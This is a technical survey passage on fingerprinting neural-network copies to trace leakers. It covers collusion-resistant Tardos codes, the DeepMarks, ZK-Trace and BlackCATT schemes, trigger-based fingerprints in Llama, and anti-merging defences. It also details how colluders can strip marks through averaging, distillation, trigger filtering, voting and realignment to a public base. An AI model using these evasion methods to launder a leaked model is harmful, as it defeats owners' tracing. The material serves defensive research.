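A distributor could also skip the code and add a random pattern to every weight, as spread-spectrum marks do with pixels. If a coalition averages its copies and adds noise, the correlation limit is √(N/(2 ln(n/ε))) copies. With n/ε of a million, the limit is about 6,000 copies for a billion weights and 190 for a million values.

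That figure is optimistic. It assumes that every weight can carry an independent mark of the same strength without harming the model, and that the coalition's noise is only as strong as the marks. Noise ten times as strong would reduce the limit to about 600 copies, and the model may well still work with that much noise, since the marks have to be small compared with the weights. Fine-tuning, pruning and quantization disturb the weights further.

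The calculation also assumes that the tracer can subtract the original model weight by weight. A coalition can prevent this with a function-preserving transformation, which changes the weights but not the model's outputs. For example, it can reorder the units in one layer and rearrange the next layer to match. This moves the weights to different positions, so the correlation vanishes unless the tracer can undo the reordering.

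*DeepMarks* (Chen, Rohani and Koushanfar, 2018) avoids one form of this problem by averaging a layer's weights over its output channels, the separate signals that the layer passes to the next one. The average does not depend on the order of the channels, so reordering them leaves the mark intact, but averaging also leaves far fewer values to carry the mark.

### DeepMarks

DeepMarks was an early attempt to put a collusion-resistant code into the weights of a neural network. It used codes that Trappe, Wu and colleagues had designed for images. These codes add a shared pattern for each 1 and subtract it for each 0, and the 1s that all members of a small coalition have in common identify the coalition.

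In an example with seven recipients, the last two have the codewords 1100110 and 1110001. If they average their copies, the tracer reads +1, +1, 0, −1, 0, 0 and 0. Only the first two readings exceed the threshold of 0.85. No other pair of recipients shares 1s at exactly those two positions, so the tracer can name both colluders.

Chen and colleagues tested a code for 31 recipients on two small image classifiers, using 10,000 random coalitions of each size. With up to five colluders, the number the code was designed for, the tracer found every colluder and accused nobody else. Marking did not reduce the classifiers' accuracy.

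With larger coalitions, the share of colluders found fell to 19.35% and the rate of false accusations rose. The distributor would on average find the same share, 6/31, by naming six of the 31 recipients at random. Each codeword has a 0 at six positions, and six colluders can between them have a 0 at all 31, leaving no position where they all have a 1. The distributor then can't tell from the reading who they are.

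DeepMarks depends on reading the codeword exactly. The 2019 version of *DeepMarks*, by Chen, Rouhani and colleagues, tested an attack in which recipients embed new fingerprints of their own. Embedding them in a different layer had no effect on the original mark. Embedding them in the same layer corrupted an average of 6% of the bits in one classifier and 1% in the other, and the tracer found far fewer of the colluders in small coalitions. *ZK-Trace* tested a DeepMarks-style code in experiments where the tracer misread some bits, and the code led to false accusations in half the coalitions. The rate was 58% among coalitions small enough for the code to handle in theory.

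One way to reduce this fragility is to keep the full readings, as VectorMark does, instead of rounding them to bits. *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes* does this by giving each recipient one of 1,000 perpendicular vectors. It then trains a layer of 73,728 weights until the layer's projection points along that vector. After averaging, the cosine between the projection and a recipient's vector is again about 1/√c for each of c colluders, or 0.41 for six, and about zero for innocent recipients. The scheme could still tell colluders from innocent recipients after the colluders had set 80% of the weights to zero. But it can't have more recipients than the vectors have dimensions, here 1,000.

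*Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing* (Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González, 2024) applied these marks to federated learning, in which several organizations train a shared model without pooling their data. Each organization trains its own copy and sends only the resulting changes to a server, which averages them. If the copies carry fingerprints, so do the changes, and one participant's mark can leak into everyone else's copy. Training a copy towards its own vector also pushes it away from all the others, which cancels these leaks. The paper reports that the weight marks worked in federated learning without significant loss.

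### Two marks in ZK-Trace

ZK-Trace, a scheme from September 2026, combines federated learning with a Tardos code. The researchers simulated ten monitoring stations that jointly train a classifier to recognize interference with satellite navigation. If a station leaked its copy, an adversary could find out which kinds of jamming the classifier misses. The researchers repeated most of the tests on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs.

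The server adds a secret Tardos codeword to each copy just before sending it out, so the shared model does not change. The mark has two versions. The weight mark stores 512 bits in 4,800 scaling factors, which set the strength of the signals inside the network. The feature mark stores 2,048 bits in the network's internal responses to 2,048 fixed inputs. For each input, the tracer takes the 512 numbers that the network computes just before it chooses a class, projects them onto a direction and reads the sign. Reading either mark requires access to the inside of the model.

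Where the table lists two figures, the first is for satellite navigation and the second is for CIFAR-10. A coalition counts as traced if the tracer named at least one member and nobody innocent.

| | Weight mark | Feature mark |
|---|---|---|
| Bits | 512 | 2,048 |
| Colluders planned for | 2 | 3 |
| Coalitions of two traced | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Coalitions of three traced | 95% / 75% | 100% / 100% |
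| Coalitions of eight traced | 15% / 0% | 76% / 100% |
| Accuracy lost, in percentage points | About 4.5 | 4.8 / 6.1 |

The tracer accused no innocent station in any of these tests, but with only ten stations, a coalition of eight leaves just two that it could wrongly accuse.

### A bound that allows for misread bits

In the ten-station tests, the tracer misread 12% to 15% of the weight mark's bits even when a single station leaked its copy unchanged. ZK-Trace therefore needs a limit on false accusations that holds no matter how many bits the tracer misreads.

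Tardos's proof already works for any pirate codeword, but it uses the same loose estimate at every position. ZK-Trace calculates the limit afresh for each suspect model. For n recipients, the probability that any innocent score exceeds the threshold Z is at most

n × e^(−αZ) × M₁ × M₂ × … × M_m.

Here M at each position is the average of e^(α × points) for an innocent recipient, given the secret bias and the symbol the tracer read. Any positive α gives a valid limit, so a program searches for one that makes the limit small. It also tracks rounding errors so that the result is a true upper limit. An accusation is certified only if the limit is below the permitted probability. A score above the threshold without a certificate is only a lead for investigators.

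Like Tardos's proof, the calculation holds regardless of where the errors came from or whether they are independent. It requires only that the recovered symbols carry no information about an innocent recipient's codeword beyond what the biases provide.

The researchers tested the certified procedure on weight marks from 16 training runs, with a permitted false-accusation probability of 0.001 per investigation. It identified the owner of each of the 160 single copies. They then averaged every possible pair of copies within each run, which gave 720 pairs. The procedure identified a colluder in 712 of them and never accused an innocent station. All eight misses were on CIFAR-10.

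The researchers proved that the tracer would miss fewer than 1% of pairs if random errors changed 4% of the bits. The proof does not cover these tests, because in the averaged models the tracer misread 11% to 14% of the bits on which both copies should have agreed. The tracer still caught nearly every pair, even though the marking assumption failed at those misread bits.

The 512 available bits would leave less margin with more recipients. At a misreading rate of 14%, the planning formula, which uses the constant π²/2, gives about 350 bits for two colluders among ten stations. For 10,000 recipients, it gives about 610, which is more than the mark can hold.

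### The cost in accuracy

A loss of four to six percentage points is large for a fingerprint, and it affects every recipient. Losses on particular kinds of interference can be larger than the average. The rate at which marked copies recognized each kind fell by 10.9 points on average, and by as much as 18 points for one kind.

The small carrier is probably part of the reason. Before marking, the 4,800 scaling factors of the CIFAR-10 model form a vector of length 7.3. Pushing 512 nearly perpendicular projections to a size of 1 takes a vector of length √512, or about 23, so the mark is about three times as long as the vector that carries it. The scheme with 73,728 weights reduced accuracy only from 97.64% to 97.53%, but on handwritten digits, a much easier task. A large language model has far more weights to spread a mark over, but ZK-Trace's results do not show how much accuracy it would lose.

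### Removing the mark by distillation

A leaker can also use distillation, which trains a new model, called the student, to imitate the marked one. The student starts from its own random weights, and its training never compares them with the marked model's weights, so it doesn't inherit a mark stored there. In ZK-Trace's tests, distillation erased the weight marks of every scheme tested, including its own. The students were about 80% accurate, compared with 93% for the original satellite classifier and 85% for the one trained on CIFAR-10. Distillation therefore lowered accuracy, and it also requires data and computing power to train the student.

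The feature mark is meant to survive distillation. It survived in all 20 runs in which the student learned to reproduce the teacher's internal features, and in 19 of 20 when the student also had a different architecture. But it disappeared every time the student learned only from the teacher's outputs, so a leaker who knows about the mark can avoid it by distilling that way.

Recipients can also attack their own marks directly. ZK-Trace makes the directions public and keeps only the codewords and biases secret, so a recipient can work out its own codeword and train the copy to carry a different one. Flipping every bit can backfire, because it can produce an extremely negative score, which the tracer treats as a sign of tampering. The most successful attack wrote opposite bits into the weight mark and random bits into the feature mark. With as much training as the server had used to embed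 a mark, 5 of 20 copies escaped tracing. With twice as much, all 20 escaped, and with four times as much, none did, because the weight scores were negative enough to reveal tampering. The attacker cannot see these scores, so it has to guess when to stop.

### When the distributor is the leaker

All these schemes require trust in the distributor, because a leak from its own server looks like a leak by the recipient. A dishonest distributor could also frame a customer by publishing that customer's copy. The limit on false accusations does not protect against this, since the distributor knows every codeword.

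ZK-Trace partly addresses this problem with a registry. When a station enrols, the server records a cryptographic commitment to its codeword, which works like a sealed envelope that a judge can open later. The server cannot then swap in a different codeword to match a leaked copy, but it can still embed the registered codeword in another copy. ZK-Trace notes that signed delivery receipts would help prove which copy the server issued. A receipt would still not show whether the server or the station leaked that copy.

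The "ZK" in the name stands for zero knowledge, a kind of proof that lets a station show it holds a private key without revealing the key. The proof confirms who is taking part in a dispute but does not clear anyone, because a guilty station also has a valid key.

Asymmetric fingerprinting, which cryptographers introduced in 1996, removes the need to trust the distributor because only the recipient ever has the finished copy. Suppose a studio has two versions of every scene. Through a procedure called oblivious transfer, the recipient gets one version of each scene without the studio learning which. If that exact combination later appears online, the studio could have produced it only by an extremely lucky guess, so a judge can treat it as evidence against the recipient.

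The studio still needs to find a suspect. One solution is to let it learn only half of each codeword. The studio uses that half to trace the leak, and the judge then checks the hidden half against the pirate copy. An innocent recipient whom the studio has framed would match the hidden half no better than chance.

Tardos codes complicate this, because the distributor has to keep the biases secret from recipients. If the distributor could misstate the biases after a leak, it might claim that the symbols an innocent recipient's copy shares with the pirate copy were rare, which would inflate that recipient's score. *An Asymmetric Fingerprinting Scheme based on Tardos Codes* describes how a dishonest distributor can use its knowledge of the biases to attack older asymmetric protocols, and proposes a protocol designed for Tardos codes.

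Sending two encrypted versions of everything would double the size of a download. *Communication optimal tardos-based asymmetric fingerprinting* (Kiayias, Leonardos and colleagues, 2015) describes a protocol that, for large files, transmits only slightly more data than the file contains. The protocol lets the distributor prove to a judge that at least one member of a coalition was involved, and it prevents a dishonest distributor from implicating an innocent recipient.

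These methods are harder to apply to a model than to a film. A studio can cut a film into scenes and prepare each one separately, but ZK-Trace's server trains all 512 bits into the same 4,800 numbers at once, which requires knowing every bit. To use oblivious transfer in the same way, a model's distributor would need two versions of each of several hundred groups of weights, and the model would have to work equally well with any combination.

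## Tracing a model by the answers it gives

If a leaker offers the model only as an online service, the tracer cannot read its weights and has to rely on triggers. Each trigger corresponds to one position in the code, and the copy's answer to it is the symbol at that position.

*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the official language of Germany. An ordinary copy answers "German", and a copy with the trigger answers "Deutsch". If "Deutsch" counts as 1 and "German" as 0, a copy's answers form a binary code like the ones for films.

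A trigger can stop working after it is used, unlike a position in a film. Each query reveals the trigger to whoever runs the service, who can then block it or retrain the model to answer it at random. Nasery and colleagues assume the worst case, in which each trigger works only once. Because codes that resist collusion are also long, a distributor may need thousands of triggers. Earlier methods could add only a few hundred triggers to a language model before its performance dropped noticeably.

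Triggers made of random words do little harm to the model because ordinary users don't ask such questions, but a leaker can recognize and filter them. Natural questions are hard to filter, but teaching a model random answers to them distorts it. Nasery and colleagues used natural questions with answers to which the model already assigned some probability. They ranked the possible first tokens (words or pieces of words) of each answer by probability, skipped the most likely ones, which together held 80% of the probability, and picked one of the next three at random. These answers had an average probability of 1.4% in the original model.

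Nasery and colleagues also limited the damage during training. After each step, they moved the weights three-quarters of the way back to their original values, and they mixed ordinary text from the original model into the training data. With these methods, they put 24,576 triggers into Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta language model with eight billion weights, and it lost little performance on standard tests.

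### Several copies behind one service

A coalition can run its copies side by side instead of merging them, sending each customer's question to all of them and comparing the answers before replying. It doesn't need to know the triggers in advance, because it can spot one when the tracer asks it and the answers differ. The coalition can then return the most common answer or the least common one, or refuse to reply. These are the majority, minority and erasure rules from film piracy.

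Colluders can also combine models that are not copies of one original. *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) combined different fingerprinted language models and suppressed their trigger answers without changing any weights. One of its two attacks succeeded less often when all the models used the same fingerprinting technique.

To defend against colluders who run their copies side by side, Nasery and colleagues assign triggers at random. Each copy receives each trigger with probability p, and the distributor records which copies have it. When a suspect service gives the unusual answer tied to a trigger, everyone whose copy has that trigger gets a point, and the tracer accuses whoever has the most points. In a test with 2,048 copies and coalitions of three, this method identified a colluder almost every time with more than about 2,048 triggers.

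The averages in this table show what evidence each rule leaves. They are calculations for three colluders and 2,048 triggers, with p set to 1/6, not test results.

| What the coalition does when answers differ | Unusual answers returned | Points for each colluder | Points for an innocent recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the most common answer | 152 | 104 | 25 |
| Returns the least common answer | 721 | 247 | 120 |
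| Refuses | 9.5 | 9.5 | 1.6 |

Refusing leaves by far the least evidence, because an unusual answer gets through only if all three copies give it. Nine such answers are still usually enough to trace the model, since the chance that a particular innocent recipient has all nine triggers is about one in ten million.

### Why the bound grows so fast

Nasery and colleagues proved that the tracer can identify at least one of K colluders among N copies, with a probability of failure of at most δ, if the number of triggers is of order

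2^K K^(K+1) log(N/δ).

Without the logarithm and the constant, this is 32 for two colluders, 648 for three, 16,384 for four and 500,000 for five. The corresponding factor in a Tardos code, c², rises only from 4 to 25.

The guarantee rests on unanimous answers, the only unusual answers a coalition has to return. The proof sets p to 1/(2K), so all K copies have a given trigger with probability 1/(2K)^K, or 1/(2^K K^K). The other factor of K is needed because a coalition may also return answers known to only one of its copies. If the members take turns supplying these, each matches about 1/K of the returned answers, while an innocent recipient matches 1/(2K). Reliably telling these rates apart takes on the order of K log(N/δ) returned answers. Dividing that number by the probability of a unanimous answer gives the bound.

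For five colluders, p is 1/10, so the chance that all five copies have a given trigger is 1 in 100,000. Even if the distributor used all 24,576 triggers, usually none would appear in all five copies. A coalition that refused to answer whenever its copies disagreed would then return no unusual answers.

The distributor cannot solve this by giving each trigger to more copies, because the score only adds points. Suppose half the copies had each trigger, and five colluders returned an unusual answer only when exactly one of them had it or all of them did. Each colluder would match a third of the unusual answers they returned, but an innocent recipient would match half and look guiltier. With this score, p has to stay small, which makes unanimous answers extremely rare.

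A Tardos score avoids the problem because an innocent person's points average zero regardless of the bias. The distributor can therefore give some triggers to nearly every copy and others to almost none. Averaged over the arcsine distribution, three colluders all share a given trigger 31% of the time, compared with 0.5% under random assignment. For five colluders, the figures are 25% and 0.001%.

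With the general constant of 23.79 and a false-accusation probability of 0.001, a Tardos code for 2,048 copies needs about 3,100 triggers to resist three colluders and 8,600 to resist five. Llama's 24,576 triggers would be enough to resist eight if they all worked reliably. Random assignment is therefore a reasonable choice against three colluders, where about 2,048 triggers worked in the test, but it scales badly as the number of colluders grows.

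The simple score also ignores the evidence in refusals. If the coalition refuses to answer a trigger because its copies disagree, at least one of those copies must have that trigger. In the example with three colluders, the coalition would refuse 853 of the 2,048 triggers. Each colluder would have about 332 of these and an innocent recipient about 142, a difference of 17 standard deviations. A tracer who gave points for refusals would easily find the whole coalition.

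However, the coalition could give the ordinary answer instead of refusing. It can often guess that answer, because most copies lack any given trigger. The tracer would then see no refusals and again depend on triggers that all the members have. A Tardos code works in both cases, since its proof still holds if the tracer reads every refusal as an ordinary answer.

### What it costs to run every copy

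Nasery and colleagues argue that large coalitions are expensive, because a service that runs K copies needs K times the computing power for each answer. This deters companies that compete on price. But the cost grows only in proportion to K, while the bound on the number of triggers grows faster than exponentially. Going from three colluders to five raises the cost of each answer by 67% and multiplies the bound by about 770.

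A coalition can also avoid much of the cost of running several copies. In the main experiments, the unusual answer was a single token, and for longer answers only the first token came from the unlikely part of the model's ranking. The coalition could therefore compare only the first token from each copy and let one copy write the rest. It could also train a new model on a large set of voted answers, paying the extra cost once rather than for every customer. Or it could average the copies' weights and run a single model from the start.

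### Ten labels for each trigger

Two years earlier, *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes* had already applied Tardos codes to triggers in a small experiment. Its network sorted images of handwritten digits into ten classes, so each trigger could carry one of ten symbols. All copies shared the same 1,000 triggers, which were images of random noise, and only the labels for these images differed between copies.

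For each trigger, the distributor draws a secret probability for each of the ten labels, then uses those probabilities to draw a label for each copy. As in a binary Tardos code, recipients whose label matches the suspect model's answer gain points, with more for a rare label, and the others lose points.

Sharing triggers among recipients saves many queries. An earlier scheme gave each recipient separate triggers, so the tracer had to test every recipient's set. With 100 recipients and one leaker, that took about 600 queries on average, compared with 18 for the shared set. The tracer sends one trigger at a time and stops once the evidence is strong enough, so the unused triggers stay secret for later cases.

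The proof that a Tardos code catches someone requires the marking assumption. With triggers, this means that a merged model must return a label that at least one colluder's copy has. If one copy labels a trigger 3 and the other labels it 7, an answer of 5 violates the assumption. The violation rate is the share of triggers for which this happens:

violations / number of triggers tested.

The experiment measured it after averaging the copies' weights, and again after the coalition had fine-tuned the result or set 80% of the weights in its filters to zero:

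| Copies used | Left as it was | After fine-tuning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0% | 2.3% | 19.0% |
| Two, averaged | 4.3% | 15.1% | 31.7% |
| Six, averaged | 5.6% | 15.6% | 29.0% |

The tracer nevertheless identified a colluder every time, including in 2,500 coalitions of six, because the surviving triggers provided enough evidence. The marks lowered accuracy only slightly, from 97.64% to 97.52%.

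Tracing failed unless all the copies began training from the same random weights. When the triggers were real digits, averaging the copies pulled the answers back towards the digit actually shown, which may not have been the label in either colluder's copy. Mixing 90% of a real image with 10% noise was a compromise between looking innocent and surviving averaging.

### Why ordinary training fails after averaging

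The good results disappeared when Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González moved their scheme to federated learning, with 100 participants and the same small network. They trained each copy on its own labels until it answered the triggers almost perfectly. The tracer caught every participant who leaked an unaltered copy alone, but when two participants averaged their copies, it missed 497 of 500 coalitions. With six, it missed all 500. Giving each participant separate triggers did not help.

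Averaging two copies can erase the different labels that each had learned well. In a simplified example, suppose a network chooses the class with the highest score, and an unmarked version gives some trigger a score of 2 for "frog" and 0 for "cat" and "truck". Training raises the "cat" score to 3 in one copy and the "truck" score to 3 in the other. If averaging the weights simply averaged the scores, "cat" and "truck" would each score 1.5 while "frog" stayed at 2, so the merged model would answer "frog".

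In deep networks the weights interact, so the outcome of merging is even less predictable. According to *BlackCATT*, the merged model's answers to the triggers often have little to do with those of the original copies. For comparison, with two colluders, a model that picked one of ten classes at random would violate the marking assumption on at least 80% of triggers, and its answers would contain no evidence about who colluded.

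Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González found that their federated copies answered the triggers using very few units of the network. They suspected that the participants' shared updates kept disturbing the units that mattered for the main task, which left only weak ones to store the labels. They therefore used dropout, switching off a random 20% of units at each training step so that no label could depend on just a few. With dropout, the tracer identified at least one member of every coalition they tested. Against six colluders who also pruned the merged model, it needed 97 queries on average. But dropout did not make the triggers resist collusion in the larger networks that *BlackCATT* tested.

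### Practising on simulated coalitions

BlackCATT, a scheme from February 2026, trains the copies so that their triggers stay readable after averaging. The federated learning server holds every copy, so it can average any two and test the result. While training participant j's copy, it picks five other participants at random and averages that copy with each of theirs separately.

Let ℓ(j, θ) measure how badly a model with weights θ reproduces participant j's labels. The loss for that participant's copy is then

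ℓ(j, θ_j) + 0.1 × Σ min(ℓ(j, θ_jm), ℓ(m, θ_jm)),

where θ_jm is the average of the weights of participants j and m, and the sum runs over the five chosen participants. The first term teaches the copy its own labels. The second penalizes an average that reproduces neither participant's labels well. It uses the smaller of the two losses because the tracer needs to identify only one member of the coalition. In the example with the frog, training would continue until "cat" or "truck" beat "frog" in the averaged model.

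The triggers begin as images of random noise, and after each training round the server also changes their pixels slightly to reduce the total loss. The copies can then differ less and still produce different labels, so the marks interfere less with ordinary learning.

In some networks, the copies gradually drift apart, and updates learned on one copy stop working on another. To counter this, the server also keeps each copy's answers to a set of reference images close to those of the average of all the copies. The images need no labels and can be unrelated to the task. The researchers used 500 paintings to protect a network that classifies photographs of animals and objects.

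### Two colluders and five

The researchers tested BlackCATT with 20 participants and 250 triggers on two image classifiers: VGG16, trained on CIFAR-10 (ten classes), and ResNet18, trained on the harder CIFAR-100 (100 classes). For each entry on missed coalitions, they picked 100 random coalitions and averaged the copies within each one. The early version is the model after 250 of the 1,500 training rounds, and the tracer tested it with the triggers from that round.

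| | VGG16, ten classes | ResNet18, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, final version | 87.6% | 70.2% |
| Coalitions of two missed | 0% | 0% |
| Coalitions of five missed | 54% | 0% |
| Accuracy, early version | 86.5% | 68.9% |
| Coalitions of two missed | 63% | 8% |
| Coalitions of five missed | 100% | 82% |

On the final models, the tracer never missed a pair of colluders, but five colluders escaped more than half the time on VGG16. ResNet18's advantage is probably due in part to its 100 possible labels, because with more labels, fewer innocent participants share the model's answer by chance.

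Early versions of the model are a serious weakness because participants in federated learning receive every intermediate model. A coalition can leak one from before the triggers have taken effect and lose little more than one percentage point of accuracy. The tracer may also not know which round the leaked model came from. When it used the final triggers on the early version, it missed 72% of pairs on ResNet18 and all of them on VGG16. Adjusting the triggers five times per round instead of once reduced the ResNet18 miss rate from 72% to 43%, but lowered the model's best accuracy from 70.5% to 69.5% and required more computation.

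A coalition can also modify the merged model before releasing it. *BlackCATT* tested pruning followed by five rounds of fine-tuning on all the colluders' data. The tracer was still likely to catch coalitions of up to three colluders on CIFAR-10 and up to four on CIFAR-100. Larger coalitions have an extra advantage because they have more data for fine-tuning. Heavier pruning let more coalitions escape but also made the model less accurate.

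The training simulates only equal averages of two copies, so a coalition might combine its copies differently. When colluders built a model by taking each layer from a randomly chosen copy, tracing worked nearly as well as it did against averaging. A service operator could also try to block tracing by refusing images that look like noise. Triggers based on natural images would be harder to spot, but they violated the marking assumption more often and slightly reduced the model's accuracy.

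### The risk to innocent participants

A Tardos code limits false accusations even when the marking assumption fails, so frequent violations alone do not endanger innocent participants. However, the limit depends on the triggers revealing nothing about the labels. BlackCATT may break this condition, because the server adjusts the triggers to fit the labels. If a trigger comes to resemble the class that many participants were given as its label, a model could answer with that class without containing any of their marks.

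The researchers set the permitted probability of a false accusation to one in a million and saw no false accusations. Testing a few hundred coalitions cannot confirm a rate that low, so the researchers repeated the test with the limit raised to 10%. The tracer never accused an innocent participant when coalitions had two members. With five members, it accused an innocent participant in 1% of cases when there were 20 or 60 participants and in 4.2% when there were 40.

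These rates may look better than they are, because the tracer stops at the first accusation and a guilty participant usually crosses the threshold first. The researchers also queried 250 models unrelated to the marked copies, so any accusation would be false. The tracer accused someone in 8.4% of these cases, close to the permitted 10%. The limit therefore held in both tests. However, tests at 10% are weak evidence that a limit of one in a million would hold, because accusations at that level depend on much rarer scores.

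Averaging copies often resembles a majority vote, and the 2023 experiment needed fewer queries when the distributor chose biases that made each trigger's labels about equally likely. With that setting, however, BlackCATT sometimes accused particular innocent participants, mainly on VGG16 after the coalition had pruned and retrained the merged model. The retrained model had lost most of its marks and followed the biases of its ordinary task, which happened to match those participants' labels. The researchers went back to more varied biases.

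### Language models since 2025

*BlackCATT* tested only classifiers, whose answers come from a fixed list. For a model that writes text, the researchers suggest training a private classifier alongside the copies to turn each response into a label. Each question could instead have several uncommon answers, which would serve as the code's symbols. Nasery and colleagues already choose each answer from three candidates, but every copy with a given trigger learns the same answer. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested Tardos labels on a large language model.

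Other recent work on language models mostly concerns proving that a suspect model came from a given owner, which is easier than identifying whose copy leaked. *iSeal* considers thieves who control every response their model gives and share known triggers so that others can train their models to ignore them. It stores part of the mark in a separate module that the owner keeps, and accepts answers that are close to the expected ones. *EverTracer* (2025) checks whether the suspect model assigns suspiciously high probabilities to texts that the owner trained the original to memorize, so it needs access to those probabilities but does not rely on unusual answers. It was tested on merged models, but only in a limited range of cases.

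Merging is also the main uncertainty for the 24,576 triggers in Llama. The bound for random assignment assumes that whenever all the colluders' copies give the same unusual answer, the tracer receives it. A service that runs the copies and compares their answers satisfies this assumption, but a model made by averaging their weights may not.

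## Copies built so that averaging ruins the model

With a tracing code, a distributor looks for evidence in whatever model the colluders release. The distributor can instead try to make merged models useless by applying a different function-preserving transformation, which leaves a model's outputs unchanged, to each recipient's copy. Every copy then works normally, but the average of two copies usually computes a different function.

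If building copies so that averaging ruins the model also stopped every other way of combining them, a coalition would have to release one member's copy unchanged. A 48-bit fingerprint, which averaging normally defeats, would then be enough to trace that copy.

### A network with two units

Copy A is a network with one input, two units and one output. Each unit multiplies the input by its incoming weight, replaces a negative result with zero and multiplies the resulting value by its outgoing weight. The output is the sum of the two units' results. Copy B has the same units in the opposite order.

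| | Unit 1 (in, out) | Unit 2 (in, out) | Output for input 3 | Output for input −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | 1, 4 | −1, 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Copy B | −1, 2 | 1, 4 | 12 | 6 |
| Average | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 0 | 0 |

The two copies give the same output for every input, but in their average the incoming weights cancel and the output is always zero.

Rescaling a unit also makes averaging ruin the model. If the distributor multiplies unit 1's incoming weight by 4 and divides its outgoing weight by 4, the weights change from 1 and 4 to 4 and 1, but the network's output stays the same. Averaging this copy with copy A gives unit 1 the weights 2.5 and 2.5, so an input of 3 produces 18.75 instead of 12.

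A third option is to flip the signs of both weights, from 1, 4 to −1, −4. Averaging the two pairs gives 0, 0, which removes the unit. Sign flips preserve the function only if the unit lets negative values through, and the units in this example do not.

### The anti-collusion transformation

Fei and colleagues used this idea to fingerprint copies of Stable Diffusion 2. They added a small module to its decoder. The module has two linear layers with 128 channels between them, and each channel has a scaling factor and an offset. The recipient's fingerprint determines the factors and offsets, and the rest of the decoder is the same in every copy.

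Before sending out a copy, the distributor uses a secret key for that recipient to reorder the channels, rescale them and flip some of their signs. The distributor then changes the second layer to match, so the module's output stays the same. Sign flips are possible because nothing between the two layers discards negative values. Making a new copy takes no retraining, and the module adds less than 1.5% to the time it takes to generate an image.

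The table shows what happened when the researchers averaged two copies. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) is lower for better image generators.

| | FID | Bits matching each owner's fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 24.0 | 99.6% |
| Two copies averaged, without the transformation | 23.6 | 75% |
| Two copies averaged, with the transformation | 79.5 | 76% |

The transformation ruined the images but left the fingerprint as blurred as before. It therefore deters collusion without making colluders any easier to identify.

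Mixing in only 10% of a second copy badly damaged the images, and adding more copies did not repair them. Images from an average of three copies measured 13 decibels against those of the unmarked model, and images from an average of 20 measured 11, compared with about 30 for other fingerprinting schemes. Fei and colleagues also tried rules other than averaging, such as taking each weight from a randomly chosen copy or keeping whichever of two weights was larger in magnitude. These produced worse images, at 5 to 6 decibels.

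Colluders cannot simply delete the module, because the decoder has learned to depend on it. The FID rose to 185 when the module was removed and was 96 when its weights were replaced with random ones. Both changes erased the fingerprint, so someone who could repair the damage would have an untraceable model. The researchers expected the repair to require considerable further training but did not report a measurement of how much.

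### Defences against merging in general

Other researchers have developed similar defences for a different problem. When a company fine-tunes a public base model for some task and publishes the result, somebody else can merge it with their own fine-tune of the same base and gain the skill without paying for the training. The company wants its model to work on its own but stop working when merged with any other.

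*Disrupting Model Merging* (Wei, Yu and Sakuma, 2025) proposed PaRaMS, a method for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. PaRaMS reorders the units in some layers and rescales the weights in others, called attention layers. To choose the new order, the researchers reversed an existing algorithm for aligning two models' units, so that it finds the order furthest from the base model's.

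MergeLock, which Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Model Unmerging*, focuses on the attention layers. These layers use certain pairs of weight matrices only through their product. If the owner multiplies one matrix in a pair by a secret matrix and the other by the secret matrix's inverse, the product does not change. The secret matrix can mix many weights together, which disguises them more thoroughly than reordering or rescaling them would.

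*Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) describes MergeGuard, a method that protects a model without keeping it exactly equivalent to the original. MergeGuard first retrains the model so that its skill depends on many small weights instead of a few large ones, then partly reverses the fine-tuning in selected places. The protected model can tolerate this damage on its own but not after merging. The protection lowered the model's own accuracy from 94.1% to 92.4% on average over eight tasks.

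The table gives one result for each method. The researchers used different models and tasks, so only the figures within a row are comparable. The last column shows the merged model's accuracy when the researchers tried to undo their own defence. They did this before merging for PaRaMS and MergeLock, and after merging for MergeGuard.

| Method | Merged accuracy, unprotected | Merged accuracy, protected | After an attempt to undo the protection |
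|---|---|---|---|
| PaRaMS | 84.1% | 7.1% | 80.3% |
| MergeLock | 78.1% | 3.8% | 5.4% |
| MergeGuard | 84.5% | 40.3% | 64.6% |

PaRaMS fails if the attacker runs the alignment algorithm in its original direction. Setting a random 10% of the weights to zero held the recovered accuracy to 64.4%, but lowered the protected model's accuracy by about one percentage point. The attack on MergeGuard brought accuracy back to 64.6%, but the base model scored 65.1% before any fine-tuning, so the attack removed the skill the company had added along with the defence.

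All three methods start from the model's full weights. Many developers publish only an adapter, a small file of changes to apply to a public base. Jang and colleagues point out that transforming the adapter alone would mean it no longer matched the base. Their method, TRAP², instead trains the adapter to work at full strength and fail at any other strength. Averaging N different adapters reduces each to 1/N of its strength, which triggers the failure. In their tests on three image models, protected adapters used alone were on average at least as accurate as ordinary ones on two models and about equal on the third.

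Most of these methods would need changes to stop recipients from averaging copies of one model. If all the copies have the same protection, averaging leaves it intact and the averaged model still works. TRAP² would not be triggered, because the changes shared by all the copies stay at full strength in the average. PaRaMS would choose nearly the same order for nearly identical copies, although its random rescaling would differ. MergeLock is easier to adapt, since the distributor can draw new secret matrices for each recipient, much as Fei and colleagues do with their keys.

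These defences also prevent honest customers from merging a copy with their own models. Wang and colleagues suggest giving authorized users the secret matrices so that they can restore the original weights. In a scheme meant to stop collusion, however, customers could use the matrices to restore their copies and then average them.

### Realignment to a public base

MergeLock's strong result held only until June 2026, when *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) described a weakness that these transformations share. The changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the weights themselves, so a protected model is almost exactly the public base with a secret transformation applied to it. An attacker who has the base can calculate which transformation best maps the protected weights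 back onto it, and apply that transformation before merging.

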